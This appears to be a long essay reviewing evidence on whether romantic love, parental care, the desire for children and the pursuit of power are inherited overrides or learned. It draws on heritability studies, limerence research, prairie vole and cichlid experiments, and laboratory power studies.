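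Newer methods use DNA from people who aren't close relatives to test whether those who share more of it are also more alike. Turkheimer (2024) writes in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?* that these estimates are generally lower than those from twins, sometimes much lower, but still above zero. Part of the gap arose because early studies missed rare genetic variants. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein and colleagues (2025) used complete genomes from about 350,000 people and, on average across 34 traits, recovered about 88% of the heritability they had estimated from family relationships.

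Children get both their genes and their upbringing from their family, so genetic differences between families may go with differences in wealth or education. Comparing siblings avoids much of this problem, because which genes each sibling inherits from their parents is largely a matter of chance. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe et al., 2022) studied about 178,000 siblings. The estimated genetic effects on education, age at first child and number of children were smaller between siblings than in the population as a whole. This suggests that some, but not all, of the apparent genetic influence on family life has another cause.

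Even if Miller's figures are right, Turner had already answered the objection with the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable. He inferred that it probably isn't hardcoded, because our ancestors had no algebra for selection to act on and a genome can't easily locate the concepts involved. Genes might instead affect the initial wiring of the brain areas that usually end up doing mathematics, or how well those areas learn. He expected similar explanations for heritable biases.

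Turkheimer gives the examples of divorce and the amount of television people watch, which are about as heritable as intelligence, yet no one inherits a circuit for watching television. He argues that every human behaviour that researchers can measure reliably turns out to be heritable. If so, we can't tell whether a value is hardcoded from the fact that it is heritable, because it would be heritable either way.

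The opposite mistake is just as easy. Genes certainly help to give people two arms, but Turkheimer points out that the heritability of having two arms is zero, since people who have fewer mostly lost one in an accident or were born without it because of a congenital disease. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the strength of someone's infatuation is

P = B + G + E

where B is the contribution of a circuit that everyone has in the same form, G is the effect of the person's own genetic differences and E is the effect of their experience. If G and E are unrelated, then

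h² = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

B drops out of the variance because it is the same in everyone and adds nothing to the differences between people. If Var(G) and Var(E) are both 4, heritability is 50% whether B is 100 or 0. An override for falling in love that everyone shared could be the main reason people do it, and a twin study would not detect it.

The increase in heritability with age is also consistent with learning. In Byrnes's example, a girl named Alice inherits rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she has never heard any. As she meets more people and reads more books, she becomes more likely to find ideas that suit her. Her identical twin, who has the same rewards, will tend to find them too. Learning would then make the twins more alike as they grow up, and their genes would explain more of how they differ from other people.

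Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values. He disagreed with Miller, and with the commenter who wanted to look for genes with isolated effects, about how genes influence traits. Miller's evidence has little bearing on that question, though it rules out a cruder theory in which genes set up a few rewards at birth and make no further difference.

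Miller also argued that the genome doesn't need to locate a concept in the brain, because selection keeps whichever genetic variants happen to produce better behaviour. Animals reliably respond to predators, mates and offspring, so he doubted that the details of wiring constrain evolution much. Turner replied with an imaginary case in which adult frogs know that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, but it has no distinctive look or feel. Evolution might be unable to make them avoid it, and we would probably never notice, since biologists study the dangers that frogs do avoid. Turner's reply is fair, because a long list of successful adaptations doesn't show how many useful ones evolution couldn't produce, or whether the successful ones relied on sensory cues.

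### The tests against the five explanations

The table applies each test to the five explanations of why people pour away sour milk. It also includes Cook and Mineka's method of teaching the same lesson about different things. Each entry gives the simplest prediction, but more than one explanation may apply to real behaviour.

| Test | Hardcoded response | Hardcoded drive | Inherited bias in learning | Convergent learning | Culture |
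|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the relevant experience | The full response appears at the first trigger | The motivation appears, but not a skilled way to satisfy it | Little or no response until the first lesson | No response until there has been enough practice | No response without other people to learn from |
| Give the same lesson about different things | The response needs no lesson | The goal needs no lesson, but the means do | Some lessons work much better than others | Equally noticeable things are equally easy to learn about | People learn whatever others teach |
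| Activate a circuit in an inexperienced animal | The response appears in its usual form | The animal seeks the goal by whatever means it has | Attention or learning changes, without a finished response | No specific response | No specific response |
| Silence a circuit | The response disappears and other abilities remain | The motivation disappears and the skills remain | New learning suffers, but old responses may remain | Many kinds of learning suffer together | Many kinds of learning suffer together |
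| Compare cultures | Same trigger and form, though people may suppress it | Same goal, different means | The same things are easy to learn, but responses vary with experience | Similar wherever surroundings are similar | Varies with what people teach, even in similar surroundings |
| Estimate heritability | Any value | Any value | Any value | Any value | Any value |

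## Romantic love and the wish for children

Raemon's override was supposed to make people infatuated and keep them together long enough to raise children. But people can fall in love without wanting children, and some want children before they have met a partner. Infatuation, caring for a baby and wanting one therefore need separate tests.

### What limerence is like

Tennov based her description of limerence on thousands of questionnaires and several hundred case studies. According to The Marginalian, the most important feature of limerence is thinking about the other person constantly and against one's will. Limerent people mostly want the other person to return the feeling, and sex matters to them mainly as a sign of that. They read hope into neutral remarks, and their mood depends on what the other person seems to feel.

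Tennov would have agreed with Raemon. She called limerence biologically determined and "instinct-like", and wrote that it "can override self-welfare". If limerence evolved to get children raised, it can also interfere with raising them. One woman she studied remembered sitting on the porch with a farewell letter from a lover, the summer her daughter turned three, and turning the girl away when she tried to climb onto her lap for a story.

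Tennov thought limerence typically lasts eighteen months to three years. In *Romantic love as regulatory co-option of maternal-bonding circuitry*, Felesina and Bode (2026) estimate that the intense early stage of romantic love lasts one to two years, although it lasts much longer in some people.

Many people say they have never been limerent. Tennov estimated from her questionnaires that about half of women and 35% of men had experienced it. A later survey by the neuroscientist Tom Bellamy put the figure at 64%. The numbers depend on the questions asked, but even in Bellamy's survey, more than a third had not experienced it. The response could still be inherited, because some people may never meet the right trigger. Tennov suspected that anyone could become limerent.

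She also found that limerence depends on a mixture of hope and doubt. Either early proof that the feeling is mutual or a clear rejection can stop it from developing. Bellamy, who became limerent about a colleague while happily married, makes the same point in NPR's *A neuroscientist explains how to break free from romantic infatuation* (2025). He thinks unpredictable rewards make the desire escalate.

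The simple learning rule can explain part of this. Suppose a warm reply to a message is worth 1, a cold one is worth 0, and *p* is the chance of a warm one. Once the person has learned what to expect, V is about *p*, and the average squared gap between what they get and what they expected is

p(1 − p)

This is 0 if the replies are always warm or always cold, and peaks at 0.25 when half of them are warm. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003) found something similar in monkeys' dopamine neurons. While the monkeys waited for a possible squirt of juice, the neurons' activity built up most when the chance of getting it was one half.

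So the need for uncertainty may come from a general system for learning about rewards, rather than one specific to love. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain longing, because many unpredictable things, such as bus arrivals, don't produce it. Something must also make another person's affection far more rewarding than most things, and an inherited drive could do that.

### Love in 166 societies

The anthropologist Ralph Linton thought that most romantic love was imitation. In a 1936 passage quoted in *Love and Structure*, he wrote that a cynic might suspect that genuine Hollywood-style love was about as common as genuine epileptic fits. He thought that other people, with a little encouragement, could imitate either one without admitting it to themselves. If he was right, love belongs under culture, one of the five explanations.

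Jankowiak and Fischer (1992), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, tested whether love was a Western invention by reading what anthropologists had written about 166 societies. They counted love as present if they found any one of five things:

- descriptions of personal anguish and longing
- love songs or folklore about romantic motives
- couples eloping out of mutual affection
- local people saying that passionate love exists
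- the anthropologist saying so

The source also had to distinguish love from lust. An elopement with no stated motive didn't count.

Jankowiak and Fischer found love in 147 of 166 societies, or 88.5%. In 18 of the other 19, the anthropologists mentioned affairs but not why people had them, and only one anthropologist clearly denied that love existed. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love*, a 2021 review, reports a later recount that left 15 societies without evidence of love. One of the stories they found was popular in China during the Song dynasty. A man called Chang Po falls in love with a woman engaged to someone else. He loses interest in his work and despairs, then learns that she loves him too, and they elope.

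This is good evidence against the idea that Europeans invented love, but it doesn't show that love is common, because a single case was enough for a society to count. Suppose only 1% of people ever fell in love, and that an anthropologist heard about the private lives of 300 people. The chance of hearing about at least one case would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Jankowiak and Fischer acknowledged that not everyone in a culture falls in love. They suspected that more Americans do than Yanomamo or Tiv, but had no figures. Romantic love could also be universal because people in different societies learn it from similar experiences. Every society has people who desire each other and aren't sure whether the feeling is mutual.

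Later surveys asked people directly about love. *Modernization, collectivism, and gender equality predict love experiences in 45 countries* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues, 2023) reports that these three conditions are associated with differences in how people experience love. But in *Is Romantic Love a Western Invention?*, Stewart-Williams describes a study that found passion, intimacy and commitment about equally strong across ten societies. Culture seems to affect love without creating it, and it strongly affects what people do about it. According to The World's *Does the West have a monopoly on romantic love?* (2014), people everywhere feel romantic love but "don't necessarily act on it".

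### Brain scans of people in love

Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki (2000) scanned 17 people who said they were truly and madly in love. During the scans, the participants looked at photographs of their partners and of friends. Arthur Aron, Helen Fisher and colleagues (2005) scanned another 17 people, who had been in love for 1 to 17 months. In both experiments, pictures of the loved one produced more activity in brain areas involved in reward than pictures of other people did. Aron's group reported activity in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine cells.

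These studies are small, and their findings would fit nearly any explanation of love. The same reward areas also respond to money and food, and they would be active whether the brain had learned to value a partner or had inherited a circuit for love.

Researchers are still unsure which brain areas are involved. Felesina and Bode report that only one meta-analysis has directly compared romantic with maternal love. The two shared only the ventral tegmental area, and this overlap disappeared under a stricter statistical test. Most of the data on romantic love came from people in long relationships, not from the newly infatuated. Felesina and Bode also cite a warning that researchers may have misidentified the ventral tegmental area.

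For 25 years, the leading account of how romantic love evolved was Helen Fisher's, in which sex drive, romantic attraction and attachment evolved as separate systems. Adam Bode argued in *Romantic love evolved by co-opting mother-infant bonding* (2023) that evolution instead reused the mechanisms that bond a mother to her baby. New mothers and new lovers both think obsessively about one person, idealize that person, want to be close to them and use baby talk.

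Felesina and Bode suggest that this happened through changes in when and where existing genes are active, without any new "love genes". That is plausible, since a few genetic changes had large effects in the burrowing mice. But Bode's case depends heavily on the resemblance between the two kinds of love, and in a *Corrigendum* (2024) he withdrew a statement that had made them look more alike, namely that the ventral tegmental area contains oxytocin receptors.

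Felesina and Bode propose useful tests of whether romantic love came from maternal bonding. If it did, people's brain activity when they think about a new partner should look more like a mother's response to her baby than like anyone's response to an equally close friend. The same genes should also affect both romantic love and maternal bonding, but nobody can check this yet because no large genetic study has measured romantic love adequately.

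### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. After mating or living together, they huddle with their partner and often attack strangers of the opposite sex. Meadow voles, a closely related species, don't form pairs.

For years, experiments on voles seemed to show that a few molecules could explain attachment. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which oxytocin made females prefer a particular male and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in their reward areas than montane voles, which have many mates. Vasopressin, a related hormone, also affects attachment. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues made male meadow voles more attached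 to a partner by adding a prairie vole gene for a vasopressin receptor to part of their brains.

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the oxytocin account more stringently by using gene editing to create three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After a week of living with a mate, males and females from all three lines preferred to huddle with that mate over a stranger. The voles also looked after their young. Mice without the receptor can't release milk, so their pups die soon after birth, but some of the vole mothers raised pups to weaning, though fewer of their pups survived and the pups were underweight.

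The drugs in the earlier experiments may have affected other receptors too. Alternatively, voles that develop without the oxytocin receptor may come to rely on something else, such as vasopressin. Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they couldn't rule it out.

Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, found that females without the oxytocin receptor were less interested in a new male at first but still came to prefer him. Some males without it preferred a stranger even after days with their partner. In the main comparison, three males preferred the partner and three preferred the stranger, and their behaviour in their first half hour with the partner predicted which they would choose. With so few animals, that prediction may not hold up. Long and colleagues suggest that oxytocin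 normally makes males more alike, so that nearly all of them bond.

These results count against any account in which one gene causes attachment, and the human evidence for such accounts was never strong. In 2008 Hasse Walum and colleagues studied 552 pairs of Swedish twins and their partners. Among men with two copies of one variant near the gene for a vasopressin receptor, 34% had faced a marital crisis in the past year, compared with 15% of men with no copies. Felesina and Bode treat such findings as illustrations, because small studies of single genes rarely hold up for complex traits.

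But the results don't weaken the idea that bonding is inherited. If anything, bonding seems well protected, because it survives the loss of a part thought to be essential. An inherited circuit might have backups because bonding matters so much to prairie voles.

Experience still affects whether bonding works. *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation* (Barrett, Arambula and Young, 2015) reports that female prairie voles isolated for three hours a day during their first two weeks were worse at forming a preference for a partner as adults. A vole also has to learn which individual its partner is, as a gosling learns its mother. Prairie voles therefore show that a mammal can inherit a bonding response and attach it to an individual its genes don't specify. People might have something similar, but they are only distantly related to rodents, and chimpanzees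 mostly lack oxytocin receptors in the reward area that matters for voles, although humans do appear to have them there.

### Whether love distorts judgement

Raemon said that limerence warped his judgement. Experiments provide some support for this, though much less than his description would suggest.

Henk van Steenbergen and colleagues (2014) tested 43 people who had started a relationship within the past six months. Those who were more passionately in love did worse on tasks that required them to ignore distracting information. With 43 people, a correlation has to be about 0.3 to be statistically significant, and at that size the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.55. The researchers also didn't test anyone before they fell in love, so perhaps easily distracted people fall in love more passionately. But Sensen Song and colleagues (2016) tested a different skill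 and reported that people in love were better than single people at stopping themselves from responding in a task with emotional pictures.

*Through the Eyes of Love* (Fletcher and Kerr, 2010) combined a larger body of research comparing people's judgements of their partners with an outside standard. On average, people were slightly biased in their partner's favour (r = 0.09, 48 studies). The effect was much stronger for their accuracy in telling which qualities their partner had more or less of (r = 0.47, 98 studies). So a man may slightly overrate his girlfriend's kindness and still know that she is kinder than she is punctual. Raemon's distortion should be at its worst in the first weeks of infatuation, and most of these couples were past that stage.

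Love also seems to make other people less tempting. In 1989 Dennis Johnson and Caryl Rusbult found that people who were more committed to a partner gave attractive alternatives lower ratings. Jon Maner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had just written about their love for their partner paid less attention to attractive faces than people who had written about something else. This looks like a much milder form of Tennov's exclusivity.

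Marking down attractive strangers may take effort, however. Simone Ritter and colleagues (2010) found that people in relationships stopped doing it when they were mentally tired or in a hurry. If so, loyalty overrides a default interest in other people, which is roughly the reverse of Raemon's account. But later evidence has weakened the theory that self-control runs out with use. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a replication by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people, and the effect was close to zero (d = 0.04).

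### Is falling in love an override?

The working test requires an inherited trigger, an inherited response and priority over other plans. Love does worst on the trigger.

Nobody has identified a cue that makes people fall in love without prior learning. Felesina and Bode point out that a mother's bond begins around birth, whereas romantic love "has no comparable trigger" and can start before, during or after a relationship. Tennov called limerence an interpretation of events, because the person has to see, or think they see, a hint that the other might return the feeling. Noticing such a hint takes a lot of learning about how people behave. Love could still start from a simple inherited cue, such as a smile held slightly too long, with learned triggers attached to it later, as in Byrnes's model. But romantic love doesn't meet the condition until someone finds such a cue.

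The response is a harder case. Tennov's limerent people described very similar experiences, and it seems unlikely that anyone taught them to think about someone all day. But she defined limerence by those symptoms, so people who loved in other ways didn't count as limerent. Adam Bode and Phillip Kavanagh (2025) surveyed 809 young adults who said they were in love and sorted them into four groups. Only about 29% were intense lovers, while 20% were mild ones. People's behaviour also varies much more than the feeling does. Chang Po neglected his work and then eloped, whereas someone else might write songs or be too shy to speak. An octopus guarding her eggs behaves far more predictably. If any part of love is inherited, it's more likely to be a pattern of attention and wanting than a set of actions.

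Priority is where Raemon's case is strongest. Jankowiak and Fischer found people falling in love despite severe punishment for it. There's also a good evolutionary reason why love might ignore reasoning, which Kowal, Bode and colleagues (2024), in *Love as a Commitment Device*, take from the economist Robert Frank. A perfectly rational partner would leave as soon as someone better came along, and nobody would want to raise a child with a person like that. Suppose that raising a child together is worth 10 to you, that being abandoned costs you 5, and that your partner leaves with probability *q*. The arrangement is worth it only if

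10(1 − q) − 5q > 0

which means that *q* has to be below two thirds. Someone who is visibly too much in love to consider leaving is a safer bet, so being irrational can pay.

Kowal and colleagues asked 86,310 people in 90 countries how likely they would be to marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they didn't love. On average, respondents were unwilling. Women, people with poorer financial prospects and people with more children cared more about love, as the theory predicts for those who would lose most from a break-up. Despite its size, the survey offers only limited support for the theory, because it measured how much people value love, not whether love stops them from leaving. People in more developed countries also valued love more, so something besides the risk of abandonment affects how much people value it.

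Love's priority also has limits. Sandra Langeslag and Jan van Strien (2016) asked 40 people, half of whom had recently been through a break-up, to think about their partner's or ex-partner's bad points. Afterwards they felt less in love. Bellamy recommends a similar technique, the "daymare", in which the person gives a favourite daydream a humiliating ending. Hunger responds to this kind of treatment to some extent, since imagining something disgusting can reduce people's appetite, but breathing doesn't.

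The best case for an override is that evolution had a reason to make lovers ignore better offers, that people in very different societies describe the same obsession, and that prairie voles have an inherited bonding response. The best case for a drive is simpler. If a desirable person's affection is extremely rewarding and the learning system responds strongly to uncertainty, much of Tennov's list follows, including the obsession and the ways it ends. This account explains exclusivity less well, because ordinary reward learning doesn't stop anyone from wanting two things at once. An inherited bias that narrows attention to one person would explain it. A drive with such a bias currently fits the evidence better than a complete override, mainly because of the missing trigger.

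### Mothers, fathers and babies

A baby is a much clearer trigger than a potential partner. It has a recognizable face, cry and smell, and a parent doesn't need to work out what the baby thinks of them.

The hormones of pregnancy change the brain before the baby arrives. Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues (2017) scanned 25 women before and after their first pregnancy and found that they had lost grey matter in areas involved in understanding other people. First-time fathers showed no such change. The change in the mothers was consistent enough for a computer to identify which women had been pregnant, and most of it remained two years later. Women with larger changes reported stronger attachment to their babies.

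Men's testosterone falls when they become fathers. In *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males* (2011), Lee Gettler and colleagues followed 624 young men in the Philippines for four and a half years. Men who started with more testosterone were more likely to become fathers with a partner. The new fathers' testosterone then fell by a median of 26% in the morning and 34% in the evening, about twice the decline in single men without children. It was lowest in fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare. Gettler's group measured the same men twice, so they could rule out that men with low testosterone are just more likely to become fathers.

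It's less clear that birth itself causes the drop. Martin Muller and colleagues (2009) compared two neighbouring peoples in Tanzania. Fathers had lower testosterone than other men among the Hadza, foragers whose fathers spend a lot of time with their children, but not among the Datoga, herders whose fathers do little childcare. The body seems to respond more to looking after a child, or living with one, than to being a father. A 2019 meta-analysis by Willemijn Meijer and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that testosterone explains how fathers behave.

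Practice matters for the brain as well. Eyal Abraham and colleagues (2014) scanned 89 first-time parents watching videos of themselves with their babies. The amygdala responded more strongly in mothers, who were the main carers, than in fathers who helped them. But it responded about as strongly in gay fathers raising a baby without a mother as it did in the mothers, so pregnancy can't be the only way to start a strong parental response.

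People without children respond to babies too. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) edited photographs of babies to make their faces rounder and their eyes larger, or the reverse. In 16 women who had never had a child, the more babyish versions produced more activity in a reward area of the brain. On Turner's argument, a genome could use a simple visual cue like this. But the women may have learned the response, because adults have seen many babies and watched other people coo at them.

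Mothers also behave towards their babies in fairly regular ways. Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries. In every country, mothers tended to respond to crying by picking up and holding the baby or by talking to it. The mothers could each have learned this separately, since holding a baby often stops the crying and every parent can find that out within a day. The babies were five months old, and by then a mother's inherited and learned responses would look the same.

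Caring for a baby often, but not always, takes priority over sleep, work and meals. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that a human mother's commitment depends on her circumstances, including how much help she has. In 1780 the head of the Paris police reported that mothers nursed only about 1,000 of the roughly 21,000 babies born in the city each year. Most of the rest went to wet nurses in the countryside, where many died. Sending babies away couldn't have become normal if parental care were an override as strong as the one for breathing.

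Even so, care for a baby who is present comes closer to passing the test for a hardcoded override than romantic love does. It has plausible sensory triggers, a hormonal system that prepares parents for it, and a well-studied counterpart in mice. People most likely inherit a strong pull towards babies but learn most of the skill of caring for them through practice.

### Whether people inherit a wish for children

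People can respond to an existing baby's face or cry, but wanting a child who doesn't exist yet depends on the thought of a future child, which is the kind of learned concept Turner thought a genome couldn't locate. Humans also had little need for an innate wish for children, since for most of human history, people who wanted sex and became attached to the resulting babies would have left plenty of descendants without planning a family.

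Contraception separates these motives. Raemon called it an alignment failure on evolution's part. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues (2020) estimated that 48% of the world's pregnancies from 2015 to 2019 were unintended, and that 61% of those ended in abortion. So many people conceive without wanting a child at that time, and people who can prevent or end a pregnancy often do.

Falling birth rates also suggest that people don't inherit a strong wish for many children. According to the United Nations, women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and just over two by 2024. In South Korea, the average fell from about six in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023. Genes can't have changed much in two generations, and there is no sign that people's capacity to love the babies they do have has collapsed. If people did inherit such a wish, birth rates should have fallen less, even with education, city rents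 and the pill.

People may want children even where birth rates are low. Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan found in *Two Is Best?* (2014) that most Europeans still thought two children ideal, even in countries where they were having fewer. Many of them may have wanted another child but lacked the money, the time or the right partner. Couples who go through years of fertility treatment want a child, not just sex. But the Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 47% of Americans under 50 without children thought they were unlikely ever to have any, up from 37% in 2018. The most common reason they gave was that they just didn't want to.

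Some people do report a longing for a baby that feels physical. Anna Rotkirch (2007) collected accounts from Finnish women, some of whom described a sudden, painful desire for a baby that went against their plans. Gary and Sandra Brase (2012) found that men get "baby fever" too, though less often. They also found that a sweet-smelling baby could strengthen the desire and a screaming one could weaken it. These findings are the best evidence for an inherited wish for children, but a drive to care for babies would produce much the same feeling. Someone who has enjoyed holding a friend's baby can imagine having one, and inherited circuits can respond to that thought.

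The simplest explanation is that people inherit drives for sex and for looking after babies, and that the wish for a child comes from these together with what they learn about family life. A weak inherited wish could exist as well, and contraception should now favour it. Sex no longer leads reliably to children, so people who want children for their own sake will tend to have more of them. The effect on the next generation is roughly

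R = h² × S

where S is how far the average parent, counted once for each child, exceeds the general average in the number of children wanted, h² is the heritability of that number and R is the resulting change per generation. If S were 0.1 and h² were 0.2 (both figures are invented), people would want 0.02 more children each generation. At that rate it would take fifty generations, or well over a thousand years, for them to want one more child.

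## Power and status

Raemon listed power, money and status as other areas where evolution had hardcoded overrides, though he found the effects of love sharper. Money is the easiest to rule out, because coins are less than 3,000 years old, too recent for selection to have built a circuit for them. Competition for rank is much older and also occurs in chimpanzees.

Power is even harder for a genome to detect than love. A lover has a face and a voice, but someone can learn that they have gained power from an email about a board vote. Someone who believes they hold power is judging what other people will do, and Turner lists thoughts about seeking power among those a genome can't detect.

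### Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary

Revolutionaries who denounce corrupt rulers often behave like them after they win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, offered an evolutionary explanation in *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008). An ancestral chief who took several wives and gave his own children more of the meat would have left more descendants. But a challenger who announced that plan would not become chief, and people don't lie well enough to hide it reliably. Selection could therefore have favoured people whose behaviour changes when they gain power. Beforehand, they honestly believe that the present chief is ruining the tribe, and they have no secret plan to abuse power themselves. They come to enjoy power only once they have it.

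Yudkowsky's direct evidence for such a circuit was a personal experience. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he began writing his side of the story, and it occurred to him that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would challenge it. The thought alone gave him a surge of pleasure as strong as that of a discovery. He sat still until it passed, which took only a few minutes and little effort, so if this was an override, it was weak.

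Another problem with the argument is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that their members mock, desert or even kill men who try to dominate them. If our ancestors lived like this, few of them had the chance to be the greedy chief in the story, although such greed could be left over from earlier apes.

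One commenter argued that power helps with almost any goal, so any capable planner, human or artificial, can work out that it is worth having. On this view, only a taste for power over other people needs a special explanation. Another commenter doubted that gaining power changes rulers' values at all, since Stalin might have approved of sending opponents to labour camps long before he could do it.

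Yudkowsky's sequence requires an appetite that stays dormant until something triggers it. The delay is plausible, since male mice start caring for pups three weeks after mating, but the trigger is harder to explain. A genetically specified trigger might rely on cues that usually accompany power, such as other people stepping aside, looking down or not fighting back. A Thought Assessor trained on these cues in the playground could later respond to less direct signs of power, such as an email from the board. But nobody has shown that people inherit such a response to gaining power.

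### A fish that takes over within minutes

Males of the African cichlid fish *Astatotilapia burtoni* have a switch for status. Dominant males are brightly coloured, defend a territory and mate, while subordinate males are drab and have smaller testes.

Burmeister, Jarvis and Fernald (2005), in *Rapid Behavioral and Genomic Responses to Social Opportunity*, kept males subordinate for two weeks. They then removed the dominant male from the tank in the dark, an hour before the lights came on, to avoid disturbing the other fish. Within minutes of the lights coming on, the subordinate male brightened and began to threaten rivals and court females. Within 14 minutes he was threatening and courting about as often as an established dominant male. Subordinates whose dominant male was still in the tank did almost none of this.

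The researchers also measured the activity of *egr-1*, a gene that helps neurons change, in a part of the preoptic area that controls reproduction. The gene was more than twice as active in the rising males as in either stable subordinates or stable dominants. The stable dominants were also chasing and courting, so the difference seems to reflect the change in rank rather than those behaviours.

The rest of the body changes more slowly. *Social Opportunity Rapidly Regulates Expression of CRF and CRF Receptors* reports that genes involved in the stress response become less active within 15 minutes, which may release the reproductive system from inhibition. According to *Two types of dominant male cichlid fish*, testosterone and other steroid hormones rise within half an hour. By the seventh day, the testes have grown, and so have the neurons that release GnRH, the hormone that starts puberty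 in mammals.

The fish could be following a simple rule, which is to stay drab while a bigger male is threatening it and otherwise turn bright. It would then not have to notice that another fish is missing, which sounds almost as abstract as noticing that one has power. *Visual Information Alone Changes Behavior and Physiology during Social Interactions* (Chen and Fernald, 2011) tested the effect of sight by putting a dominant male and a male about four times his weight on opposite sides of a sealed, clear barrier. Each side had a quarter of a flowerpot, so the two males seemed to share a shelter. The smaller male lost his colours, fled from attacks that couldn't reach him and acted like a subordinate for the full week.

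One of the male's sex hormones also fell during the first three days, but by the seventh day his hormones and testes were no different from those of males with no rival next door. Sight is therefore enough to suppress the behaviour, but lasting suppression of the reproductive system must need smell, touch or some other sense.

Seeing a dominant male isn't always enough to keep another male subordinate. In Burmeister's experiment, the rising males could see dominant males in neighbouring tanks and threatened them. The effect may depend on the rival's size, whether he is in the same territory, or a memory of having lost to him. The last of these would require learning.

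Part of the switch depends on genes. *Female cichlids attack and avoid—but will still mate with—androgen receptor mutant males* describes males that lack the usual colouring because of a mutation in a receptor for sex hormones. But testosterone alone doesn't produce the whole change. *Control of social status by sex steroids* reports that testosterone injections made males brighter and more aggressive but didn't affect courtship.

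The cichlid comes close to passing the working test for an override, since the trigger is largely something it can see and the response has a definite form. One weakness is that Burmeister's subordinates had all been dominant two weeks earlier, so they had already practised dominant behaviour. A larger weakness, for Raemon's purposes, is that a fish's rank depends mostly on its size and on whether it holds the flowerpot, whereas a person can gain rank, for example by being elected treasurer, without looking any different.

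People's hormones respond to contests, but only slightly, and nothing in people resembles the fish's transformation. In 2017 Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined dozens of studies of competition and found that winners ended up with somewhat more testosterone than losers.

### Giving people power in the laboratory

Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them or because they were always like that. Researchers can separate these possibilities by handing out power at random.

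In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) used variants of the dictator game with real money. In this game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the others have to accept it. The first experiment randomly assigned 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders, with either one follower or three. Each leader could leave the payments as they were, share more evenly, or take 50 extra points and make the followers lose 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 points and make the followers lose 180.

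| Followers | Options | Estimated chance that a leader took extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders and ran for 15 rounds. Beforehand, everyone said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the greedy option. The researchers then gave 72 of the leaders two more followers after round 5 and the fourth option after round 10. Among leaders who had rejected the greedy option in advance, 47% of those with little power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Power increased greed more in leaders with high testosterone. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but power still made them greedier.

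This result fits Yudkowsky's view, but it also has a simpler explanation. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power makes it less uncomfortable to break a social norm. Suppose instead that each person feels a fixed amount of discomfort, K, at breaking the norm, however much power they have. Anyone whose K is below the prize will give in, so more people will break the norm for a prize of 150 than for a prize of 50, even though power hasn't changed how uncomfortable they find it.

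The timing in the second experiment fits this reading fairly well. The estimated chance that a high-power leader took the greedy option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.06), and then to 39% with the bigger prize. One problem, which Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the extra followers also made greed less harmful to each person, because three people shared a loss that one had borne alone. The researchers also didn't ask leaders afterwards whether they still thought greed was wrong, so the experiment can't show the sincere change of mind that Yudkowsky described. And 53% of the low-power leaders also broke their word at least once.

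In *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) tested whether power changes attitudes. They told some participants that they would be the boss in a group task and others that everyone would have equal control. The analysis covered 192 people. Among those with high testosterone, participants who expected to be the boss felt more entitled and were more willing to say that misusing power is acceptable. But the test of whether testosterone changed the effect of power on entitlement was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). The group task never took place, so the study did not measure whether participants would misuse power.

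The two testosterone results also support each other less than they seem to. Mead and colleagues compared each person's testosterone with that of others of the same sex. Bendahan's group used the actual level and objected to the other method, because a woman with high testosterone for a woman still has less than most men. Neither group gave anyone testosterone, so something else that goes with it could explain the results.

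### Findings about power that failed to replicate

Many earlier experiments asked people only to imagine or remember having power, and some well-known results haven't held up. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power over someone were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else, apparently because power made them worse at taking another person's view. Bendahan and colleagues cite this result in explaining why power might corrupt. But Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment at about twenty universities and found no reliable effect.

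In a 2010 study of 42 people, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that holding an expansive "power pose" for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested 200 people and found that the pose made them feel more powerful but changed neither their hormones nor their willingness to take risks. If the hormonal effect had been confirmed, it would have been the closest human match to the cichlid, because a simple bodily cue would have triggered it.

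### The wish to be liked or admired

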